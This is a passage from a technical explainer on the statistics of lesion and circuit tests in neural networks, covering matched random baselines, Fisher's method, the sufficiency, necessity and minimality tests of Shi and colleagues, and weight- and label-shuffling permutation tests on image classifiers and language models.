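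Activation size matters because zeroing a neuron that usually outputs 10 changes what later layers receive far more than zeroing one that usually outputs 0.1. If the researcher picked A for being active on the task, most randomly chosen neurons will be less active. The researcher can correct for this by sorting each layer's neurons into bands by average activation and drawing the random region from the same bands as A.

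Weight lesions also need to be matched on the number of parameters. In the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B, the matrices that produce attention keys hold 3.8 million weights and the "gate" matrices of the feed-forward blocks hold 103.5 million, so zeroing each set produces lesions that differ 27-fold in size. Lesions with equal counts may still not be comparable, because zeroing a whole matrix removes a step of the computation, while scattering the same number of zeros over several matrices can leave each of them partly working.

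If a claim is about the kind of damage rather than the amount, it makes sense to match lesions on how much they disturb the network overall. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* paired each of 96 feed-forward lesions with an attention lesion in the same model and layer that changed the next-token predictions and the final hidden state by nearly the same amount. The median distance between the paired symptom profiles was still 27.2 percentage points, but that figure includes a good deal of noise. In a smaller check with ten symptoms, profiles differed by an average of 13.5 points between random masks on the same component, and by 17.3 points between attention keys and feed-forward matrices under the same mask. If the claim is that region A matters more than other regions, matching on damage is a mistake because it removes the difference the researcher wants to test.

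### How the researcher chose the region

The formula assumes that lesioning A was no more likely to do a lot of damage than lesioning a random region. Choosing A because its lesion did a lot of damage breaks that assumption. Suppose a researcher lesions 20 ordinary regions and reports only the most damaging lesion. If the lesions' effects are independent, the chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher can avoid this by naming A before measuring any lesion, or by choosing it on one set of prompts and testing it on another, as Huang did.

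Another remedy is to give the lesioned network and its comparison the same number of tries. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* looked for a damaged version of LLaVA that reproduced the mix of responses given by each of 278 people with aphasia. The search covered 4,000 configurations, which varied the layer, the share of units disturbed and the level of noise. With so many to choose from, some would match a given patient by luck. The study therefore ran a separate comparison, drawing five real configurations and five artificial profiles. The artificial profiles preserved how often each type of response occurred but not which types occurred together.

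A real configuration came within the permitted margin on at least six of the seven response categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for an artificial profile. When a match on five categories was enough, the rates were similar (62.7% and 63.4%). The damaged model's combinations of errors are therefore somewhat closer to patients' than expected by chance. However, the main result was a match on at least six categories for 97.8% of patients, and much of that is explained by the search over thousands of configurations.

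### Clusters of neurons in vision networks

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, built a procedure around matched random regions to test whether ordinary image classifiers, not trained to be modular, contain groups of neurons with distinct jobs. They defined the groups from the network's structure or activity, without looking at lesion effects, so the comparison with random groups was fair.

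Hod and colleagues first turned each network into a graph with one node per neuron (or per channel, in a convolutional network). They set the strength of the link between two nodes to either the absolute value of the weight connecting them or the squared rank correlation of their activations. They then applied spectral clustering, which looks for a division of the graph into clusters that are weakly linked to each other. It measures the fraction of each cluster's total link strength that goes to nodes outside the cluster, and tries to keep the sum of these fractions small. They clustered the whole network at once and also each layer with its neighbours, and did both with each kind of link, which made four ways of clustering. They used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

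A cluster can span several layers, so they split each cluster by layer and lesioned each piece separately, setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. For every piece, they also lesioned 19 random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer. They left out pieces with a single neuron, and also pieces that filled a layer, because the layer then contains no other set of that size to compare with.

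With 19 random sets, no single piece can have a p-value below 0.05. Hod and colleagues got much smaller p-values by pooling all the pieces in a network with Fisher's method. They ranked each piece among its random sets and converted the rank to a percentile pᵢ, low for unusually damaging pieces. The Fisher statistic for n pieces is

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

If the clusters are no different from random sets, every rank is equally likely. Placing the 20 possible ranks at 0.025, 0.075, and so on up to 0.975 gives an average −ln pᵢ of 0.98, the reference value that Hod and colleagues report. Larger values mean an excess of low percentiles. To get a p-value, they compare 2nF with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. This test assumes that the percentiles are independent, which is only approximately true because the clusters divide up the same layer.

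For the smaller networks, they trained five copies from scratch and averaged the five p-values. An average of p-values isn't a p-value, so they looked up how often five uniformly distributed random numbers would have an average that low. For example, if the five p-values average 0.1, the combined p-value is about 0.0003. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple testing, after which results were significant if p ≤ 0.025.

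Alongside F they reported an effect measure, the average over pieces of

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the accuracy lost by lesioning the piece and μ is the average loss from its random sets. It runs from 0 to 2, and equals 1 when a piece is exactly as damaging as a typical random set. Region A, with a loss of 40 against an average of 25, would score 80/65, or 1.23.

The table gives the results for clusters found from weights across the whole network. "Class range" is the gap between the image class a lesion hurts most and the one it hurts least, which should be large if a cluster serves particular classes. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks.

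| Network | F, accuracy loss (p) | Effect measure, accuracy loss | F, class range | Effect measure, class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 (1 × 10⁻¹⁷) | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 (2 × 10⁻⁵) | 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.527 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (4 × 10⁻⁸) | 0.682 | 2.12 | 0.407 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (3 × 10⁻²³) | 1.205 | 0.49 | 0.790 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 (3 × 10⁻⁴) | 0.926 | 1.13 | 0.957 |

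Across the five networks and four clustering methods, F for accuracy loss was significant in 19 of 20 cases. But the effect measure was more than two standard errors above 1 in only five cases, four of them in VGG-16.

In the VGG network on CIFAR-10, clusters are more important than random sets (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), yet the effect measure is 0.682, well below 1. An invented example with ten clusters shows how both can be true. Suppose four clusters each do five times the average damage of their 19 random sets and outrank all of them, while the other six do no damage and rank last. The top rank contributes −ln 0.025 = 3.69 to the sum and the bottom rank contributes −ln 0.975 = 0.03, so F = (4 × 3.69 + 6 × 0.03)/10 = 1.49. Each damaging cluster scores 10/6 = 1.67 on the effect measure and each harmless one scores 0, for an average of 0.67. Both F and the average effect measure are close to the published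 values.

A very low percentile strengthens the result of Fisher's method far more than a very high one weakens it, so the method detects important clusters even when most are unimportant. The effect measure describes the typical cluster and caps each cluster's contribution at 2, however much damage that cluster does. In the invented example, the ten clusters together do twice as much damage as ten average random sets would, but the measure is still below 1.

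Hod and colleagues count the VGG result as positive because they want to screen networks for groups worth studying. That seems right for this purpose. The p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ supports the claim that some clusters matter unusually much, but it doesn't show that clusters generally matter more than random sets or identify the important ones. To make a claim about one cluster, a researcher would have to lesion many more than 19 random sets for comparison.

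The clusters mostly didn't specialise in particular image classes. F for class range was significant in two of the 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 network, and the effect measure was below 1 in all 20. Hod and colleagues found more coherence when they generated an image to excite each piece's neurons as strongly as possible. In 15 of 20 cases, disproportionately many pieces responded more strongly to their image than random sets did to theirs, which suggests that neurons in a cluster often respond to related visual features.

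The number of clusters affects the size of these results. In the CIFAR-10 network, dividing the neurons into 8, 12 or 16 clusters gave F values of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.50 and effect measures of 0.910, 0.737 and 0.682, respectively. The qualitative conclusion was the same for all three.

Redundancy could also explain why lesioning a cluster does more damage than lesioning a random set of neurons of the same size. If a network has several near-copies of a neuron, clustering will tend to put them together. Lesioning the cluster removes every copy, while lesioning a random set leaves some of them working, so the cluster can do more damage without performing a distinct sub-task. Hod and colleagues reply that clustering by activations should pick up near-copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet it didn't reliably find more important clusters. They also retrained the CIFAR-10 network without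 the regularisation that encourages redundancy, and report that many of the results became stronger. But their appendix gives identical figures for the lesion and image-generation tests on those retrained networks, which looks like a copying error, so the first reply is more dependable.

### Targeted and random lesions in language models

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compared targeted lesions in Gemma-3-1B with random lesions that zeroed the same number of weights. The intact model's replies averaged 27.4 in length. Zeroing all the key matrices in the first 13 layers cut this to 2.9, while zeroing 3.8 million random weights left it at 27.3. Zeroing the gate matrices reduced the replies to a single item, usually punctuation. After the equivalent random lesions, replies were still far longer, averaging 36.3 in one tabulation and 26.5 in another.

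Each comparison used only three random draws, so a random-region test could not give a p-value below 0.25. Sixteen more draws would have lowered that minimum to 0.05. The lengths after random key lesions were very consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the targeted result was about 24 standard deviations away. If such lengths were normally distributed, p would be roughly 0.002, but three values are too few to check that assumption. The difference in length is unlikely to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear, because the control matched only the number of weights and not how far each lesion disturbed the network.

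The choice of score also matters. Targeted lesions were no worse than random ones when scored by the share of replies with at least one symptom of aphasia. That share was 80% after the key lesion, against 83% after random lesions, and 90% against 97% for the gate matrices. Length is probably the better guide for the gate lesion, because the symptom checklist works poorly on a reply that consists of one punctuation mark. But length isn't consistent either. When the lesion zeroed only 75% of the weights, replies were longer after damage to the "up" matrices, another part of the feed-forward blocks, than after random damage (40.7 against 29.1).

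In the picture-naming experiment, disturbing random units reproduced patients' errors about as well as disturbing a targeted set. In its main analysis, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* applied noise to units drawn at random from all 5,120 in a layer. A control analysis confined the noise to "language units", those whose activations changed most during the naming task. Over 20 random seeds, the share of patients matched on at least six categories differed by 1.08 percentage points between the two analyses, well within the variation from one seed to another.

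This comparison had little chance of revealing a difference. For each patient, the study kept the best match among thousands of configurations, so the search could easily hide a modest advantage for the language units. In the main analysis, a single seed matched 90.9% of patients on average, which left limited room for improvement. Which units receive noise may still matter for individual patients. Using each patient's best combination of layer, share of units and noise level, the study matched 97.8% of patients with the best of 50 random seeds, but only 55.8% with the median result. Some of that drop comes from no longer choosing the best of 50 attempts, and the rest could reflect which units the noise happened to affect.

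## Testing whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal

A random-region test can show that lesioning region A does unusual damage, but not whether A could do the job alone or whether some of A is unnecessary. Researchers who propose a circuit usually want to claim that it can do the job alone and has no unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues turned these claims into five hypothesis tests, which they applied to six circuits, two built by hand and four that other researchers had found in trained models.

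A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation graph. Here the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, plus the input and output, and an edge connects two nodes when one's output forms part of the other's input. Removing an edge changes only what one node receives from another, so it is a finer lesion than silencing a whole head. Shi and colleagues run a circuit by itself by replacing the values on every edge outside it. They knock it out by replacing the values on its own edges and leaving the remaining edges, its complement, running. The replacement is either zero or the activation from a prompt with its key words changed (token replacement).

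They score a circuit by its faithfulness to the model M on a task,

F(M, C) = the average over prompts of |s(M(x)) − s(C(x))|²,

where s is the task score. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference distribution | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | How far the circuit's share of wins is from 50% | Binomial, with a win probability of 0.6 | Circuit and model do not perform equally well |
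| Independence | Across prompts, the complement's score is unrelated to the model's | Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion | The same statistic after shuffling the model's scores among prompts | The complement retains information relevant to the task |
| Minimality | Removing this edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge, over 90% of the time | Share of irrelevant edges that it outdoes | Binomial, with probability 0.9 | The edge is unnecessary |
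| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | Binomial, with probability 0.9 | The circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more harm than knocking out a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits that do less harm when knocked out | Binomial, with probability 0.9 | Knocking out the circuit does more harm at least 90% of the time |

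### Three tests against an ideal

The equivalence test's name is confusing because its null hypothesis is near-equality, unlike in an ordinary equivalence test. Rejecting the null therefore counts against the circuit.

The p-value is calculated using a win probability of 0.6, the most uneven case that the null hypothesis allows. Suppose the circuit scores lower than the model on 8 of 10 prompts. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, has a probability of 0.18, so the null hypothesis is not rejected and the circuit passes. If it scores lower on 80 of 100 prompts, the probability is about 0.00002 and the circuit fails. The test also ignores the size of each difference. A circuit therefore fails if its logit difference is 0.001 below the model's on every prompt, but passes if it is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the others.

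The independence test checks whether the complement's score on a prompt is related to the intact model's score. If the circuit alone produces the behaviour, the two scores should be unrelated. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) can detect curved relationships between them as well as the straight-line ones that ordinary correlation detects. For every pair of prompts, it measures how close the model's two scores are and how close the complement's two scores are. HSIC is large when pairs that are close on one measure also tend to be close on the other, and near zero when the scores are unrelated.

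HSIC has no natural scale, so the p-value comes from a permutation test. Shuffling the model's scores among the prompts breaks any link with the complement's scores while keeping both sets of values. Suppose the model and the complement both score high on the same four of eight prompts and low on the other four. There are 70 ways to distribute the model's four high scores, and only the observed arrangement and its reverse give an HSIC as large as the observed one, so p = 2/70, or 0.029. With real data, Shi and colleagues draw random shuffles and report the share with a larger HSIC. They don't add 1 to the numerator and denominator of that share, so their p-value can be zero.

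A test of independence doesn't measure whether the complement can do the task. A complement that answered every prompt correctly with the same score would pass, because a constant is independent of everything. A complement that only guessed could fail the test if some feature of the prompts, such as how common the names are, shifted its score and the model's in the same direction. Researchers should therefore report how well the complement does the task alongside the p-value.

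To test minimality, Shi and colleagues need to know how much the score changes when they remove an edge that doesn't matter. They don't yet know which of the circuit's edges are irrelevant, so they make "inflated" circuits by adding a random path from input to output that contains at least one new edge. They assume the added path is irrelevant, remove one of its new edges, and record the average absolute change in the score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get the reference distribution for each edge of the real circuit.

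An edge can fail this test even if it matters more than most irrelevant edges. Suppose removing an edge changes the score more than removing any one of 850 out of 1,000 irrelevant edges. The null hypothesis requires more than 900, and 850 is over five standard deviations short, so the test declares the edge unnecessary. Shi and colleagues test every edge separately, so they divide the significance level by the number of edges. The circuit fails if even one edge is still declared unnecessary after that correction.

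### Two tests against random circuits

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests compare the candidate with random circuits. Shi and colleagues build these by taking random walks along the graph's edges from input to output and combining the paths until the circuit reaches a chosen size. This ensures that information can flow through every circuit, whereas edges picked at random might not form a path from input to output. However, the random circuits aren't matched to the candidate layer by layer. If each step is equally likely to go to any later node, a walk will pass through a given late node more often than a given early one.

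The test uses 100 random circuits, a quantile of 0.9 and a significance level of 0.05. If the candidate's true chance of beating a random circuit were exactly 0.9, the number it beats would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 90. The chance of beating 95 or more would be 0.058, which is just too high to reject the null hypothesis. The chance of beating 96 or more would be 0.024, so the candidate has to beat at least 96. Beating all 100 gives p = 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

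The earlier rank test, (k + 1)/(B + 1), also happens to require 96 wins out of 100. But it tests whether a randomly drawn circuit would be likely to rank as high as the candidate, while the binomial test checks whether the candidate is in the top tenth, and their results diverge as the number of random circuits grows. With 1,000 random circuits, a candidate that beats 920 passes the binomial test, because 920 is clearly more than 90%. Its p-value on the rank test is 81/1001, or 0.081, because 8% of random circuits do at least as well.

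The test also gets harder to pass as the random circuits get larger, because a random circuit with most of the model's edges may contain the whole candidate and so should be about as faithful. Shi and colleagues therefore vary the size and compare two curves, one showing how often the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit and the other showing how often a random circuit contains the candidate. If the candidate alone produces the behaviour, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only by containing it.

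### What the tests found in six circuits

The two hand-built circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's seen so far. Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues repeated text in a two-layer model, while the docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, supplies the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The other two are in GPT-2 small, where the indirect-object circuit performs the Mary-and-John task and the greater-than circuit completes a range of years.

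| Circuit | Replacement value | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Independence p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion | Zero | Identical to the model | 1.000 | Pass |
| Compiled: reversal | Zero | Identical to the model | 1.000 | Pass |
| Induction | Zero | 3% | 0.669 | Pass |
| Indirect object | Other names | 24% | 0.01 | Fail |
| Greater-than | Another year | 7% | 0.000 | Fail |
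| Docstring | Other argument names | 10% | 0.01 | Accounts differ |

All four discovered circuits fail the equivalence test because each scores below the model on most prompts. The compiled circuits tie with their models on every prompt, so there are no wins to count. Shi and colleagues count them as passing because they are equivalent to their models by construction.

The caption to Shi and colleagues' main table of results is misleading. It defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis and a cross as a retained one, which would mean that the compiled circuits failed every test. The text and the p-values show that a tick means a pass. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with p = 0.669, and an appendix explains that retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 has the same caption. The docstring circuit's minimality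 result is harder to interpret, because the main text and the table give it a pass, while the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the reference edges.

Passing these tests is weak evidence, like any non-significant result. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence and independence tests both count a retained null hypothesis as a success, and that their paper did not study how often the tests miss a real failure. A circuit likewise passes the minimality test when the test fails to find a superfluous edge. Correct compiled circuits pass the tests, but finding out whether incorrect ones fail would require deleting known edges from a compiled circuit and counting the rejections.

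The induction circuit's pass on independence is especially hard to interpret. Its HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which both failed with p = 0.01. One possible reason is low power, since the induction data contain only 40 text sequences, though the scores are on different scales and the rounding is coarse. Another is the kind of lesion. All three circuits that passed had their edges set to zero, while all three that failed received activations from an altered prompt. An altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so it may leave a trace of the original score that zeroing would remove. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the circuits that passed were better or just had harsher lesions.

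The comparisons with random circuits are more favourable. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits with 90% of them. The 90% result is less surprising than it looks, because a random circuit that kept each edge with a probability of 0.9 would contain all of a 50-edge candidate only 0.5% of the time. Still, it shows that these circuits include edges that the model can't easily do without. In the comparison of the two curves, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

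In the partial necessity test, knocking out each of the four circuits did significantly more harm than knocking out random circuits of the same size drawn from that circuit's complement. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the difference was no longer significant for the docstring circuit. Drawing from the complement makes the test easier to pass because the random circuits can't include the candidate's own important edges.

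Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those whose individual removal mattered least. The greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit did so after losing about 20%. Removing edges together is a useful check on the minimality test, which removes one edge at a time and so can label two edges unnecessary when each is a backup for the other. In the indirect-object circuit, some removals raised faithfulness and others lowered it, probably because some of the circuit's heads make the right answer less likely.

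### When knocking out everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues found that, under token replacement, knocking out the whole model changed the score less than knocking out only the greater-than or indirect-object circuit, even though disabling the whole model should do at least as much harm as disabling part of it. As the random circuits used for comparison grew, the circuit's advantage over them shrank steadily with zeroing, as one would expect, but stayed constant with token replacement.

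Part of the explanation is that token replacement on every edge is equivalent to running the intact model on the altered prompt, because each edge takes the value it would have on that prompt. The model therefore still produces a sensible output, but for a different prompt. If the altered prompt mentions neither Mary nor John, the difference between their logits should be close to zero.

An invented example shows how a smaller lesion can then do more damage. Suppose the circuit adds 4 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 0.5, for an intact score of 3.5. Replacing everything brings the score to about 0, a change of 3.5. If only the circuit is replaced, the rest of the model still favours "John", so the score falls to −0.5, a change of 4. The squared changes are 12.25 for the whole model and 16 for the circuit. The measurement is correct, but the extra damage comes from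 leaving the opposing parts in place and doesn't make the circuit more than fully responsible for the task.

Shi and colleagues conclude that knock-out results alone can't establish a circuit's quality, particularly with token replacement, where the results depend on quirks of the altered prompts. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a study of how to find circuits whose components interact, caps its measure of necessity at 1, the value reached when patching the circuit has the same effect as patching every candidate component. A circuit therefore scores no higher if patching it does more damage than patching all the candidates. In the invented example, the uncapped ratio of distances would be 4/3.5, or 1.14, and the cap reduces it to 1.

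### Random baselines in 2026

Later studies have mostly kept the comparison with random circuits and dropped the idealised tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outranked all of its random sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) kept only random edges in one experiment and ablated random edges in another. Both experiments covered four models and used the number of edges at which the discovered circuit first recovered 85% of the model's performance. The discovered circuits outperformed the random ones by 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points, so the random circuits recovered practically nothing.

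Such a result shows that not just any set of edges would do, but it is a weak test. When random circuits of the same size recover nothing, a mediocre circuit will beat them as decisively as a good one. Larger random circuits, like those of Shi and colleagues, would make the comparison more informative. The animacy study also repeated the search on three discovery sets. Pairs of the resulting circuits shared between 80% and 100% of their combined edges, so the result depended little on which examples the search used.

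Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### Do the surrounding layers matter at all?

A sufficiency test can succeed for a trivial reason. If the model doesn't need a certain layer on a given prompt, a researcher can disable everything in that layer except region A and see no change, and would see no change without A either. Shilov and colleagues guard against this in their search for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which they call communities. They apply three lesions to the same set of layers, all by zeroing neurons at the last position of the prompt, and measure how far the next-token prediction moves:

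- Zero the community. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7 (necessity).
- Zero every other MLP neuron in those layers. It must be at most 0.2 (sufficiency).
- Zero the community and every other MLP neuron in those layers. It must be at least 0.7 (layer necessity).

The second and third lesions spare a few "always on" neurons, which are important on more than 20% of prompts. Without the third condition, a community could count as sufficient on a prompt where those layers contribute nothing.

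Zeroing the six vowel neurons described earlier gave a median divergence of 4.99. Zeroing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four always-on neurons gave 0.053, and zeroing all but the four gave 3.15. The six therefore preserve the prediction when kept with the four. This shows sufficiency only among the neurons in those layers, since the attention heads and the MLPs in the other 26 layers keep running. Zeroing six neurons also moved the prediction further than zeroing nearly all 86,016. This is a mild version of the anomaly that Shi and colleagues found, so the effect isn't peculiar to token replacement.

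These thresholds don't give a p-value, and the search tries thousands of communities and many combinations of layers on each prompt, so some will pass by chance. Shilov and colleagues estimated how often this happens by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves every community's size and layers. On about 850,000 prompts, the real communities passed all three tests 9.94% of the time and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The real communities do much better, but the shuffled rate is high enough that a pass on a single prompt means little. The shuffled communities still contain the influential neurons, and a community may sometimes pass because of just one of its members.

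The vowel neurons also show why minimality and necessity can conflict. With everything else in the six layers zeroed except the always-on neurons, keeping just two of the six vowel neurons gave a mean divergence of 0.07, almost as good as the 0.06 with all six, so a researcher looking for the smallest sufficient set would stop at those two. But removing those two and keeping the other four raised the divergence only to 0.65, below the 0.7 threshold that Shilov and colleagues use for necessity, because the other four largely took over. Where there is redundancy, a set large enough to be necessary will contain members that a minimality test would discard. Other communities are organised differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

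*ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies artificial networks constrained by maps of real nervous systems, takes a similar position on sufficiency. It accepts that several different subsets can be sufficient, and argues that a claim of sufficiency can be interpreted only alongside its tolerance, its search budget and an interface-only baseline. The baseline serves much the same purpose as layer necessity, since it measures how much task performance remains without the proposed circuit.

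### Avoiding the complement

All these sufficiency tests require the researcher to disable the circuit's complement, which is everything outside the circuit. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, avoid this step because the complement is difficult to define, especially when the circuit is a single component. The complement of one attention head is nearly the whole network, and a model with all of that disabled can't do anything.

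They study how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Their score G is the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are", so it should be positive for the singular sentence and negative for the plural one. For a component C, they calculate

necessity = (G_singular − G_mean) / G_singular

sufficiency = (G_singular − G_swapped) / (G_singular − G_plural).

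G_mean is the score on the singular sentence when C's activations are replaced with their average values, and G_swapped is the score when they are replaced with those from the plural sentence. Suppose G is 3.5 for the singular and −3.5 for the plural. If averaging lowers the score to 1.4, necessity is 2.1/3.5, or 60%. If swapping lowers it to −0.7, sufficiency is 4.2/7, also 60%. Each pair is also run in reverse, starting from the plural sentence.

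Here, sufficiency means only that changing C is enough to change the verb while the rest of the network works normally. A high value does not show that C could determine the verb alone. A head that just carries the subject's number from one position to another could score 100% and still depend on earlier neurons to detect the number and later ones to use it.

Yao and colleagues define the size of a circuit as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons for which both measures reach 50%. They rank the neurons on 400 sentence pairs, measure the effects on 192 others, and interpolate circuit sizes between powers of two. In Pythia-1B, the circuit at the subject's position shrank from 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps to 21 after 18,000, although the model had already learned agreement by step 2,000. The 50% cut-off is a convention about effect size rather than a significance test. A stricter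 cut-off would give a circuit at least as large, so the count of 21 depends on the threshold as well as on the network.

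## Shuffling positions, weights and labels: which hypothesis each shuffle tests

Comparing a region with random regions changes which parts the researcher selects but not the trained network. Researchers can instead randomise the labels of the inputs, the weights, or everything the network learned in training. Each choice tests a different null hypothesis, because a shuffle provides evidence only about the structure it destroys. Any structure it preserves is present in both the real and shuffled versions, so it can't account for a difference between them.

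| What the researcher randomises | What stays fixed | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons belong to the region | The trained network and the size of the region | The region's neurons differ from others in the same pool |
| Which weight goes to which connection within a layer | The architecture and each layer's collection of weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their sizes |
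| Which label goes with which input | The network and its activations | The activations are related to the label |
| All the weights, by starting again from an untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the method of analysis | Training produced something that the method detects |

### Nine colour detectors in one branch

InceptionV1 is an image classifier in which most layers divide into four parallel branches. Neurons in one branch receive no input from the other three until the branches rejoin. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour in an early layer are in the same branch, which holds only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

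If a neuron's branch has nothing to do with what it detects, the nine labels were equally likely to fall on any nine of the 256 neurons. There are C(256, 9) such sets, about 1.13 × 10¹⁶, and C(32, 9) = 28,048,800 of them lie entirely within the branch. So

p = C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) = (32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 2.5 in a billion. This is a permutation test that needs no random draws, because the formula counts every possible arrangement. Voss and colleagues state only that the probability is below 1 in 10⁸. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons. They put that probability below 1 in 10²⁰, and the same formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³.

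The formula takes the labels as given, although people assigned them by inspection. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the network's first 1,056 neurons into families by looking at images that excite each neuron and at its connections to neighbouring layers. They call the families ad hoc and say they gave many neurons only a few minutes' attention.

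Random labelling mistakes would make little difference to the conclusion. If the labellers had missed three colour detectors in other branches, so that this branch really held 9 of 12, the chance of finding at least nine here would still be only about 4 in ten million. Biased labelling would be more serious. The labellers looked at the weights leading into each neuron, and the size of those filters can reveal the branch, which could have influenced how they labelled doubtful cases.

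Labelling whole neurons can also miss features that several neurons represent together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It found additional curve detectors that can't be seen by examining one neuron at a time. Some of the network's curve detection may therefore lie outside the 30 labelled neurons.

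The null hypothesis also assumes that one colour detector's position doesn't affect where the others are. If similar detectors instead form as a group, and the group lands in a branch with probability proportional to the branch's size, all nine would be in this branch one time in eight. Voss and colleagues suggest that such groups could form when the early part of a branch develops features useful to the later part, which in turn favours more features of that kind. The tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that colour detectors group together, but not that they are more likely to form in this particular branch than its size would predict.

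Researchers need to train a network several times to show that a type of branch reliably acquires a certain function. The best evidence of this kind comes from AlexNet, an older image classifier whose first two layers are split into two branches. Black-and-white edge detectors form in one branch and colour detectors in the other. Voss and colleagues report that this division recurs when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have two early branches, and when the training photographs show places instead of objects. They also saw dozens of small clusters in AlexNet's later layers, but found it hard to be sure that these weren't patterns in noise. A permutation test would be more useful for those clusters than for a pattern as obvious as nine out of nine.

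Filter size is a rival explanation for the InceptionV1 result. The colour branch has 5 × 5 filters, while its neighbours use 3 × 3 or 1 × 1, so the detectors might form there because they benefit from larger filters. Voss and colleagues reply that the next layer contains similar features, yet its 5 × 5 branch specialises in curves, not colour. This makes filter size unlikely to be the whole explanation, although larger filters might favour different features at different depths. Shuffling the labels can't settle the question, because the same 32 neurons are both separated from the rest and have larger filters. Training a network with the same filter size in every branch could settle it.

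The calculation also doesn't test whether the network's classifications depend on the colour branch. A researcher would have to lesion the branch to find that out.

### Shuffling the weights within each layer

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, shuffled weights to test whether image classifiers divide naturally into groups of neurons with strong internal connections and weak external ones. Like Hod and colleagues, they used spectral clustering. They scored each network by its normalised cut, or n-cut, which is the sum that spectral clustering tries to minimise. With 12 clusters, dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average fraction of a cluster's link strength that crosses its boundary. A lower n-cut means the network is easier to divide.

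A few large weights among many small ones can lower a network's n-cut even if training hasn't organised the network into groups. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, divided the shuffled network into clusters again, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling keeps the architecture and the set of weights in each layer, but changes which connection has which weight. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled networks, p = 1/51, or about 0.02.

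The table gives averages over five training runs. Pruning sets weights to zero during the last part of training until 90% are zero. Dropout silences random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty discourages large weights.

| Network | Training method | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |
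| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning, dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning, L1 penalty | 10.063 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruning | 10.462 | 10.034 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.844 | 8.283 ± 0.117 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning, dropout | 6.341 | 7.977 ± 0.206 | 5 of 5 |

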